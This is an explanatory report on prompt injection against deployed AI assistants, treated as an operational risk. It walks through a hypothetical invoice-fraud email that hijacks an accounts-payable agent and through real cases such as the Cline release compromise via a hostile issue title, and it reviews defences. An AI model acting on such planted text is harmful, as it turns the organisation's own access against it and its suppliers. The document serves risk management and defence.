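# Prompt-level exploitation of deployed AI assistants as an operational risk

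## AI assistants with access, and what operational risk means

Prompt-level exploitation of an AI assistant means using the text that reaches it to make it serve an outsider's purpose with access it already has. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a simple case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. An attacker puts instructions into a phishing email. An assistant that monitors the mailbox opens the email as part of its job, follows the instructions and downloads malware. No employee has to click on anything, and the attacker needs no password.

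A deployed AI assistant is a language-model product that an organisation uses internally or offers to its customers. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from all the text so far and adding it. Its maker trains it further so that the continuation is usually a helpful reply. Deployed assistants include chatbots on shop websites and programs that summarise an executive's mail or edit a company's code, and they differ greatly in what they can access.

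### What an assistant reads

A prompt is text that a language model may treat as something to act on. In everyday use, the word means the question a person types, but the model receives much more. Its context is everything it reads before it responds, which in a workplace product usually has four parts.

The developer's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, come first. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's classification of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a sentence or two stating that the model is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The user's request comes next, along with the earlier turns of the conversation. The third part is retrieved content. A separate search system finds documents relevant to the request, and the software pastes them into the context. In NIST's illustration, a user asks about a company's income and then about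 its cash flow, and the software adds two documents on the company's results to the instructions and the conversation. With retrieval, an organisation can update the information its assistant uses without retraining the model. The last part is the results returned by tools, which the next section explains.

The developer's instructions, an employee's request, and any retrieved web pages or emails all reach the model as text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. The people who wrote them have very different standing, and a retrieved page or email could be from anybody.

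### What an assistant can do

A model on its own only produces text. A tool is a function the assistant can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line. In the cycle NIST describes, software prompts the model, and the model's output selects a function and supplies the inputs. The software runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A system built this way is called an agent.

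The agent also needs credentials, typically secret keys or tokens that identify it to each service, so that a mailbox or database will accept its calls. The permissions attached to those credentials determine what the calls can do. Privileged access means permission to read sensitive data, change records, run code, move money or alter other people's access. It is easy to grant too much access without noticing, even to products that don't sound dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

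When an assistant only answers questions, a person decides what to do with the text, but an assistant that can act makes changes itself. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from answering to acting as a shift from harmful output to harmful action, and notes that an agent may open a file, run code or carry out a financial operation before any human reviewer intervenes.

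The distinction between assistants that answer questions and agents that act is not always clear. An assistant that only answers questions about confidential files still has privileged access because it can read them, and NIST describes attacks in which planted text leads such a system to leak private data or misreport a source. Some organisations also feed a model's answers into another program, which may run them as commands without human review. It is therefore safer to ask where an assistant's output goes than whether its vendor calls it an agent.

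Adding tools has also become easy. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside systems. Zhang and colleagues report that by December 2025 more than 10,000 public servers offered such connections, including to file systems, databases and cloud services. An assistant that a company bought to answer questions can start taking actions as soon as someone connects it to one of these servers.

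### An accounts-payable assistant

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts-payable team, which pays its suppliers, uses an assistant with its own login and three tools. The assistant can read the shared mailbox where suppliers send invoices, look up contracts, and prepare payments in the finance system. It cannot release money itself, so a clerk checks each payment and releases it.

The clerk asks the assistant to process the invoices that arrived overnight. By the time it prepares the first payment, its context contains the finance team's standing instructions (match each invoice to its contract and flag any difference), the clerk's request, a supplier's email with an invoice attached, the contract terms, and the finance system's record of that supplier. The company controls most of this but not the email, which either the supplier or someone posing as the supplier wrote. The assistant has to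 read that email to process the invoice.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case in which a procurement agent has far wider permissions, including broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step.

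### What counts as prompt-level exploitation

The usual technique is prompt injection, which means supplying text that makes a model depart from the instructions of those it works for. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text to the assistant, and indirect if the attacker places it in content the assistant reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect kind. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the system hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

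NIST draws the same distinction by who the attacker is. The system's main user carries out a direct attack, while a third party carries out an indirect one, often with the main user as the victim. Direct injection is the obvious worry for a public chatbot, because strangers can type to it. For the accounts-payable assistant, the obvious worry is indirect injection, which can happen even if the assistant is kept off the public internet. The British government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, explicitly states that internal systems are vulnerable too.

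Injection is a technique, and it results in exploitation only when the assistant's access ends up serving the attacker. If the model ignores the planted line, there has only been an attempt. The "outsider" can be an employee of the company. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to. The employee counts as an outsider because they lack the authority to delete those logs.

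People often confuse prompt-level exploitation with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objected to the confusion in a March 2024 post on his site. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh reproduces in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters of the model itself.

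Official sources distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection less clearly. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, and also describes injections that contain a jailbreak. *AI Insights* at one point describes jailbreaking as an attempt to reach the model's internal workings, which seems wrong, or at least misleading, because a jailbreak changes what the model will write but gives no access to its internals. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by objective, with injection hijacking the system's task and jailbreaking producing content that breaks the maker's rules, and they add that attackers often combine them.

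For an organisation, the attacker's objective is the more useful test. Someone who talks a public model into writing forbidden text has not gained access to anyone's mailbox or ledger. A message can lead the accounts-payable assistant to prepare a payment to the wrong account without asking for anything the model's maker would forbid. Because the assistant is meant to prepare payments, training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection.

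Attackers also use their own AI, which is a separate matter. Zhang and colleagues note that language models help with writing and refining code, which lowers the skill needed to produce malware. An attacker can download a model whose maker has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), remove its tendency to refuse with a little extra training, and run it with no provider keeping logs. The target of the resulting malware may not use AI at all. This is conventional intrusion, meaning unauthorised access gained through a software flaw, malicious code or stolen credentials. Listing the target's own AI tools would do little to prevent it.

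An assistant's unprompted mistakes are harder to separate from exploitation in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and, without any attack, disables security updates because they require reboots. The accounts-payable assistant might likewise misread a decimal point and prepare a payment ten times too large. Narrowing an assistant's permissions limits the damage from both mistakes and exploitation, because both depend on those permissions. Their frequency differs, since mistakes occur at the model's error rate, while an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again. After a loss, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a mistake or an attack caused it unless the company kept the text that the assistant had read.

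### Operational risk and the risk register

The standard definition of operational risk comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from "external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

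Other organisations do not have to use this definition, but it suits prompt-level exploitation well. If an instruction planted in an email leads to a payment to a fraudster, the definition covers the loss whether the cause is called a failed system or an external event. It also covers a fine for leaking suppliers' data. A customer-facing chatbot goaded into insulting people is a more doubtful case, since most of the harm may be to the company's reputation. The definition does not specify which event type a loss belongs under.

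Organisations track such risks in a risk register, which NIST's glossary entry *Risk Register* describes as a central record of current risks and related information. The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has a line for each risk, with a short description of what could happen, a category, estimates of likelihood and impact, and a rating that combines the two. The line also lists the planned response, its cost and the person accountable for the risk. The register lets senior managers compare a risk in the payments team with one in a data centre and decide where to spend money.

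NIST uses the category mainly to group entries so that managers can combine registers from different departments. It probably matters more in practice, because departments tend to be responsible for particular categories. Suppose the manufacturer files a misdirected payment by its assistant as a cyber attack. The security team then handles it with familiar controls such as patching and malware scanning, which may not catch an email made up of ordinary sentences. If the company files it as payment fraud, it goes to finance, whose usual control is to telephone the supplier on a known number before paying into a new account. That check works whether the sender deceived a clerk or a program. If the company files it as a software error, whoever runs the assistant may adjust its instructions and do nothing more.

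The category also determines where losses are recorded. If three such payments are recorded under three headings, nobody sees a pattern, and next year's estimate of likelihood is too low. For larger banks, the record can also affect how much capital they must hold, because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's formula uses average losses over the previous ten years, although national supervisors may exclude those losses from the calculation.

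An organisation that has given an assistant access to its mail, records or payments therefore needs to know how prompt-level exploitation differs from the intrusions its existing defences address. It also needs to decide under which class to enter the risk and record any loss, and what to write down about each AI tool with privileged access before anything goes wrong.

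## How an outsider's text becomes an authorised action

Suppose a fraudster with no login to any of the manufacturer's systems wants the accounts-payable assistant to send a supplier's money to the wrong bank account. Five things must happen in order. The fraudster's text must reach the assistant's context, and the model must treat it as something to act on. The model must then select a suitable tool, and the tool must run under the assistant's credentials. Finally, the result must leave the company or stay somewhere it can do harm later.

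An attempt can fail at any of these steps, and most attempts do. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, reports that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public injection competitions achieved their aim. This low success rate is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can send another email for almost nothing.

### Getting text into the context

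*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the model processes its whole context as text. An outsider can add words to that text in three ways.

The simplest route is the assistant's chat window. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 incidents and studies, includes the case of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 someone posed as an administrator in messages to Freysa, and it transferred $47,000. Freysa's makers were running a contest to get the agent to do this, so the money was closer to a prize than to stolen funds. The attacker does not always have to type the message. In the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, a web link carried the attacker's prompt into the victim's session.

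The assistant may also read the attacker's words while it works, in an email, a shared document, a web page or a calendar invitation. The victim may not have to do anything unusual. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email was enough to leak data without the victim clicking anything. One planted page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. But the attacker usually can't control when the assistant reads the text or what it is working on at the time.

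The remaining route is through software already on the machine, which can start the assistant and give it a prompt as a user would. Malware hidden in packages of the Nx build tool did this on developers' computers in 2025. Such an attacker is already running code on the machine and uses the prompt to exploit the assistant's abilities and access. A related flaw, in the coding tool Cline, required no malware. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, a local server that came with Cline accepted connections without checking their origin, so any website a developer visited could put prompts into a running agent.

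The fraudster in the accounts-payable example relies on the assistant reading their email. Posing as an existing supplier, they send a plausible invoice to the shared mailbox and say that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance team has already approved the new account. A spam filter or an injection filter might stop the email, but it contains little for an injection filter to detect.

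Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty at Amazon in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They built 90 simulated tasks, including office work and marketplace disputes, with text planted to corrupt the agent's work. One defence removed suspicious passages before the agent read them. In tests with two models, it completely removed 78–85% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only 26–34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure, as the fraudster's email does.

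### Why there is no built-in line between instruction and data

A language model reads its context as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. It produces a tool call as it does any other text, by predicting one token after another, and the software recognises the result as a request to run a function. Nothing in this procedure separates instructions to follow from material to read. The word "pay" starts as the same numbers whether it appears in the finance team's instructions or a supplier's email.

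Developers try to add the missing distinction by putting markers around each part of the context to show where it came from, and model makers train models to give some parts more authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the ranking in several vendors' documents. The maker's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's messages, while retrieved documents and tool results have no authority.

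The model learns this ranking from examples, and nothing enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, even when its label shows otherwise. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly calls most current separation methods best-effort heuristics.

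Software can't just delete every instruction from incoming documents, because legitimate documents are full of them. An invoice, for example, is a request to pay. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. That instruction is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content if the user wants a summary.

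Zhang, Bertran and colleagues therefore count planted text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. I think this definition is more useful for a business because it also covers text that contains no command.

A supplier has the authority to tell the manufacturer what it delivered, but the finance team decides which bank account to pay. The fraudster's email can succeed without ordering the assistant to do anything.

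Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee the separation. Imagine an ideal detector that looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to tell whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

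where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of representation are. It runs from 0, if their distributions are identical, to 1, if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their initial representations overlap and the error can't be zero.

The argument is weaker for the model's later layers, where a token's representation also reflects its position and the words around it. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there but do not prove it. The assumption is plausible, given how often attacks still work, but the impossibility is less absolute than they present it. They also rule out only a narrow guarantee, that the model's decisions about tools never change when someone rewords or re-encodes the same message. A model that accepted the fraudster's claim in every wording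 would meet that guarantee. Their result does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that use a program outside the model to authorise tool calls.

Detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a customer service agent. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity at an early layer whether a query contained an attack, but interventions on that activity had almost no effect on whether the model complied until layer 19. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

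Even without a firm boundary, many attacks fail at the model. In the Amazon tests, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim) averaged 17.0% across five models with no added defence. None of the five is among the strongest models now available. Two of them, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed the planted text in about one run in eight. They openly resisted it in 25% and 44% of runs respectively, and in most of the remaining runs they did not visibly react to it. A company that looks for attacks only in its assistant's replies would therefore miss many of the failed ones.

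The accounts-payable assistant has a good chance of stopping the fraud at this point. Its standing instructions require it to flag differences, and the finance system's record shows the supplier's old account. The attack continues only if the assistant accepts the email's claim that the finance team has approved the change.

### From the model's output to a payment

The model now has to call a tool that serves the attacker's purpose. If the assistant has no such tool, the attack ends or the attacker has to settle for something smaller. Some companies also check each call against a list of the tools the task should need. This can catch an assistant that starts sending emails when its job is to summarise a report. It won't catch the accounts-payable assistant preparing a payment with the wrong account number, because preparing payments is part of its job.

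Zhang, Bertran and colleagues found that checks on tool calls rarely help in such cases. Two defences of this kind blocked 0% to 9.7% of the corrupted calls that reached them, although each result is based on only 26 to 64 calls. A stricter defence, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and requires details such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13% of their ordinary tasks.

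Next, the tool runs, and the finance system checks that the assistant's login is valid and has permission to prepare payments. Both checks pass, but the system has no information about whose words led to the request. The attack would fail here if the login lacked that permission, or if the finance system rejected any account that differed from the supplier's record. The account check works regardless of what the model has read.

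The prepared payment then waits for the clerk's approval. The clerk sees a familiar supplier and the expected amount. Comparing the account number with the supplier's record would expose the fraud, but a clerk who has approved hundreds of correct payments from the assistant may release this one out of habit.

An attacker can extract information without any obvious tool call. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a spreadsheet cell contained instructions for an assistant to include other customers' data, encoded as control characters, in its answer. The assistant only produced text, but the Mac Terminal program interpreted the characters and sent the data out in a network request.

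An attack can also persist. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between planted text that stays in a document or mailbox, which works again only if the assistant retrieves it, and text that enters the assistant's long-term memory, which affects every later conversation. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to ask whether its summary had helped. Whether the user answered yes or no, the assistant saved a malicious instruction to memory. The accounts-payable assistant has no such memory, but the fraudster's email remains in the mailbox. If the company later let the assistant update supplier records, one successful email could redirect every future payment to a supplier.

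### The Cline release

An attack on Cline in early 2026 shows how much damage one planted sentence can cause, and how much of that damage depends on things other than the prompt. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an assistant to sort issues on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. Issues are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. Each new issue started an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read it and responded. The settings let any GitHub user trigger the job and gave Claude access to a command line. The software pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

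In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a hostile title could make Claude install a software package from a location an outsider controlled. The installation ran the outsider's code before Claude could inspect it. This worked in all of his attempts, which he made on a copy of the project. In a note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stresses that he did not conduct overt tests on Cline's own repository.

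The prompt got a stranger's code running on a temporary machine, which by itself would have done limited damage. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), reports that the job could write to issues and read the project's code but not change it. According to Khan, the only secret directly exposed was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. With this access alone, an attacker could have run up a bill or posted nonsense, but could not have published a new version of Cline.

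A shared build cache made that possible. GitHub's automated jobs use the cache to store files for reuse, and any job on a project's main branch can write to it. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from the same cache. Code running in the issue-sorting job could therefore push out the genuine files and store altered ones for the release job to load. This part of the attack exploits GitHub's storage rules and involves no language model.

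The release job held the tokens needed to publish Cline. They were meant for nightly test versions but also worked for full releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher or package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both. The tokens remained valid until someone revoked them, so a thief did not have to use them immediately.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and followed up several times over the next five weeks but got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes the maintainers had removed the assistant and begun replacing the tokens, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. They checked their work on a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan they had working credentials. He passed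 this on, and Cline assured him it had replaced them all.

On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, Likhith (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads in just under eight hours. His company, StepSecurity, flagged the release after 14 minutes because it had bypassed Cline's usual publishing pipeline.

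Rizwan calls the payload benign and its effect on users low. Likhith is more worried because OpenClaw runs in the background with broad access to files and commands. He also points to a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions older than the one the script would have installed. Rizwan is probably right about the harm that occurred, but an attacker could just as easily have used the same token to deliver real malware to everyone who downloaded the release.

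Someone appears to have targeted the flaw before Khan's post disclosed it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found in GitHub's public archives that an unknown user had posted an issue with an injected title on 28 January, twelve days before the disclosure, apparently copying it from Khan's publicly visible test project. Khan also saw suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. The evidence that this issue led to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. Bargury identified the package named in the injected instruction to Claude, but could not recover the script it would have downloaded and run. Khan calls the issue-sorting assistant only the "most obvious path".

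Any of several changes would have limited the loss. The assistant could not have run the attacker's code without a command line. Without the shared cache, the attacker could probably have reached only the Anthropic key. Short-lived tokens would have expired by 17 February, though a faster attacker could still have used them on the first night. If someone had answered Khan's report in early January, the attack would probably not have happened. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a command line while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and has replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

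### How many stages attacks reach

Brodt and colleagues argue that these attacks have come to resemble malware campaigns. Their "promptware kill chain" has seven stages, though an attack can skip some. The attacker's text first enters the context (initial access) and overcomes the model's refusals (privilege escalation). It then gets the assistant to report what it can reach (reconnaissance), survives beyond the current session (persistence) and fetches new instructions from the attacker (command and control). Finally, it spreads to other users or systems (lateral movement) and achieves the attacker's goal (action on objective).

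The paper reviews 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. By the count in its table, 22 reached at least four stages, although other passages give lower totals. Nine reached five stages and none reached six. The share reaching at least four rose from none of the three cases in 2023 to seven of the 12 in 2024 and 15 of the 21 from January 2025 to January 2026.

These figures show that attacks have become more elaborate, but not what a typical attack looks like, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases. Many are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to show how far an attack can go. Only two of the 36 attacks maintained command and control through prompts alone. Most of those that ran code on a machine used ordinary malware for command and control. The Cline attack also used conventional techniques once the attacker's code was running.

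The number of stages in an attack is also a poor predictor of the loss it causes. The fraudster's email to the accounts-payable assistant would need only two stages: initial access and action on objective.

### Nine properties that distinguish injections

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues proposed instead classifying each injection by nine properties, which cover the user's task and the system as well as the planted text. Each property has two possible values and affects which defences can work. The table applies the nine properties to the fraudster's email.

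| Property | Possible values | The fraudster's email |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Trusted or untrusted under the system's policy | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text, or several that work together | One piece |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Visible |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or in need of decoding or translation | Readable |
| Conditionality | Always active, or active only under a stated condition | Always active |
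| Agent state | No lasting change, or a change to the agent's memory or settings | No lasting change |
| Topic | Related or unrelated to the user's task | Related |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Only the content (the account number) |
| Original task | Preserved or disrupted | Disrupted, since the real supplier goes unpaid |

A company can use these properties to find gaps in its defences. Showing the clerk the full text of each email would help against hidden instructions, but the fraudster's email contains none. A filter that examines each document separately may miss an attack split between two web pages, such as one that Chang and colleagues describe against the coding agent Devin. Limiting which tools the assistant can use does little against an attack that changes only the content of an expected action.

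The properties also reveal gaps in testing. Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks (standard sets of test attacks) for every pairing of values from two different properties. Nineteen of the 144 pairings (13%) were missing from all nine. Most of these involved less common attacks, such as those that alter an agent's memory.

Chang and colleagues then rewrote 40 attacks from one benchmark to be conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at the content of an action. Against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, none of the originals succeeded, but 17.5% of the rewritten versions did. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because they chose this model partly for its strong performance on the originals. Even so, a buyer who saw only the original score would have had little warning about emails like the fraudster's, which has two of the three added properties.

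## How this differs from conventional intrusion

Most organisations already defend against conventional intrusion with patches, malware scanners and alarms for unusual logins. How much these defences help against prompt-level exploitation depends on how the two kinds of attack differ at each stage.

| Stage | Conventional intrusion | Prompt-level exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A software flaw, malicious code or a stolen password | Text in something the assistant reads |
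| Execution | Software processes the attacker's input by fixed rules | A model interprets the text, and the result can vary between attempts |
| Credentials used | Stolen ones, or those of the program under attack | The assistant's own, which the attacker never has to hold |
| Further privilege | Another flaw, or an administrator's password | Often unnecessary, because the assistant already has the access |
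| Traces | Malicious files, strange processes, logins from odd places | Expected kinds of action by an expected account, plus the text behind them |
| Repair | Patch the flaw, remove the malware, change the passwords | Reduce the assistant's access and add checks outside the model |

### Comparing the stages

An attacker who uses prompts needs neither a software flaw nor malicious code to get in. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks through rule files, which developers download to guide their coding assistants. These files are plain text, so a malware scanner would have little to find, and a neutrally worded line can pass for a normal project requirement. In tests with 314 hostile instructions, success rates ranged from 41% to 84% against mid-2025 versions of two popular assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The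 difference from conventional intrusion is one of degree, because many conventional intrusions also begin with ordinary text, such as a phishing email that persuades an employee to reveal a password.

A more fundamental difference is that the same hostile prompt can lead an assistant to take different actions, because assistants usually choose each token with some randomness. A database that receives the same hostile input twice will normally do the same thing both times. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty ran one of the attackers' prompts through Claude ten times on the same computer, and it worked twice. Some conventional exploits are unreliable too, but engineers can usually find the condition that makes them fail. If a security team replays a hostile prompt once and nothing happens, that is very weak evidence that the prompt is harmless.

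An attacker can also give a model a goal instead of the step-by-step procedure that malware needs. When text planted by Liu and colleagues told an assistant to find cloud credentials, the assistant began scanning the whole disk, judged this inefficient and switched to the user's home directory. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading a web page, notes that the attacker need not know the format of the network request, because the model constructs it.

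Prompt-level exploitation and password theft both let an attacker act under a valid identity, but prompt-level exploitation does not require stealing anything. The assistant logs in from its usual location with its usual key, so an alarm for unusual logins does not trigger. Changing the key, the standard response to a theft, does not stop the next hostile email.

Whether a hijacked assistant's actions look ordinary depends on what the attacker wants. When an email assistant forwards a message for an attacker, the action looks like normal use in any log. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, hijacked coding assistants created user accounts and changed login settings, which existing monitoring has a fair chance of catching.

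Conventional intruders often enter through a minor account and then try to gain administrator rights, which is called privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues also use the term for getting a model to do things it would otherwise refuse, which is a little misleading because the assistant's account has the same permissions before and after. An attacker who needs more permissions usually has to return to conventional methods, as in the Cline case, where the attacker reached the publishing tokens through a shared build cache. Brodt and colleagues also observe that conventional intruders study a target before they break in, whereas a planted prompt, once inside, can make the assistant report what it can reach.

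### Why SQL injection has a fix

According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the most dangerous misunderstanding about prompt injection concerns how to fix it. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a database attack that security staff have known about for nearly 30 years. In the agency's December 2025 post, David C argued that the comparison leads them to expect the wrong kind of remedy.

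Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command to return or delete every customer's orders. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the name. The program supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank, so the database cannot interpret any of it as part of the command.

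Parameterised queries fix SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and values differently, and the developer only has to keep the two separate. A language model makes no such distinction, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. He advises organisations to expect some risk to remain whatever precautions they take, and to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

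Other researchers give a similar technical explanation. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling data flow in agents, points out that syntax-based remedies are enough for SQL injection because SQL passes through a well-defined parser. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, add that natural language has no grammar that distinguishes commands from data.

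Narisetty and colleagues nevertheless call prompt injection an old class of vulnerability. Attackers have repeatedly exploited systems that carry commands and data on the same channel. Telephone networks, for example, once sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice, and callers could forge the tones until the industry moved them to a separate channel. In their reading, separating commands from data worked where attempts to recognise hostile input failed. They expect the same for AI agents, with the separation enforced by ordinary software that decides which actions to allow.

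They tested one such system, Progent, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, though they tried only one attack template on a weak model. David C recommends the same kind of safeguard, and neither side expects changes to the model itself to solve the problem, so they disagree less than they seem to.

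Contrasting prompt injection with conventional flaws can also make those flaws sound easier to repair than they are. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, in which oversized input spills into the part of memory that controls a program. Engineers needed about three decades of partial measures to contain it, including changes to processors, operating systems and programming languages. Even a complete fix only helps where developers use it. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. Software patches also cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

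Vendors can patch many faults in the software around a model, which stops many individual attacks. Liu and colleagues list several such faults, including one in GitHub Copilot that let planted text switch on automatic approval of the assistant's own commands. A vendor can fix this by making it impossible for the assistant to change that setting. The patch blocks one way that hostile text can cause harm, but the model is still susceptible to such text, and that underlying weakness has no patch.

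Brodt and colleagues raise a different objection, that the SQL comparison understates the damage. In their table, SQL injection affects a database, while a hostile prompt can affect everything an application has permission to use. The difference seems to be one of degree. David C notes that SQL injection sometimes lets an attacker run code as the database server, and a prompt sent to an assistant with no tools may achieve almost nothing.

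Prompt injection and SQL injection can also occur together. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a visitor's plain-language request into SQL and run it with permission to use every table. An attacker can ask for something destructive in ordinary words, and the model writes the harmful command. Parameterised queries give little protection because the model writes the whole command, not just the values inserted into it. A database login that can only read a few tables would still limit the harm.

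### The confused deputy

David C suggests that organisations think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and stop thinking of prompt injection as code injection. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the source of the term, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the operating system checked the compiler's permission,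 found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy could not trace the problem to any line of the code. The compiler was correct as written but became unsafe when someone gave it an extra permission. It then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file.

Hardy's team first added a command for switching between the two kinds of authority, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. Under this design, the customer supplies a capability for the output file. A customer with no access to the billing records has no capability for them and so can't begin the attack.

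An AI assistant with its own login resembles Hardy's compiler, since it holds the organisation's authority while handling text from people with less. But the compiler's code already kept statistics and debugging notes apart, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system which it was writing. A model can be wrong about whose purpose it is serving, so letting it declare the purpose would not be enough. In *Silent Egress*, the confusion is about what the user intended. An agent that fetches a page for someone may treat instructions on that page as part of the request.

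This supports David C's word "inherently", at least for the model, but Hardy's remedy can still work for the tools around it. Suppose an assistant writes reports and emails them out. If its email tool accepts any address, a line planted in a source document can supply the attacker's. The tool can't send the report there if it can only reply to the person who asked for it. The model may still be just as confused, and the report may still contain false statements, but the attacker won't receive it through that tool.

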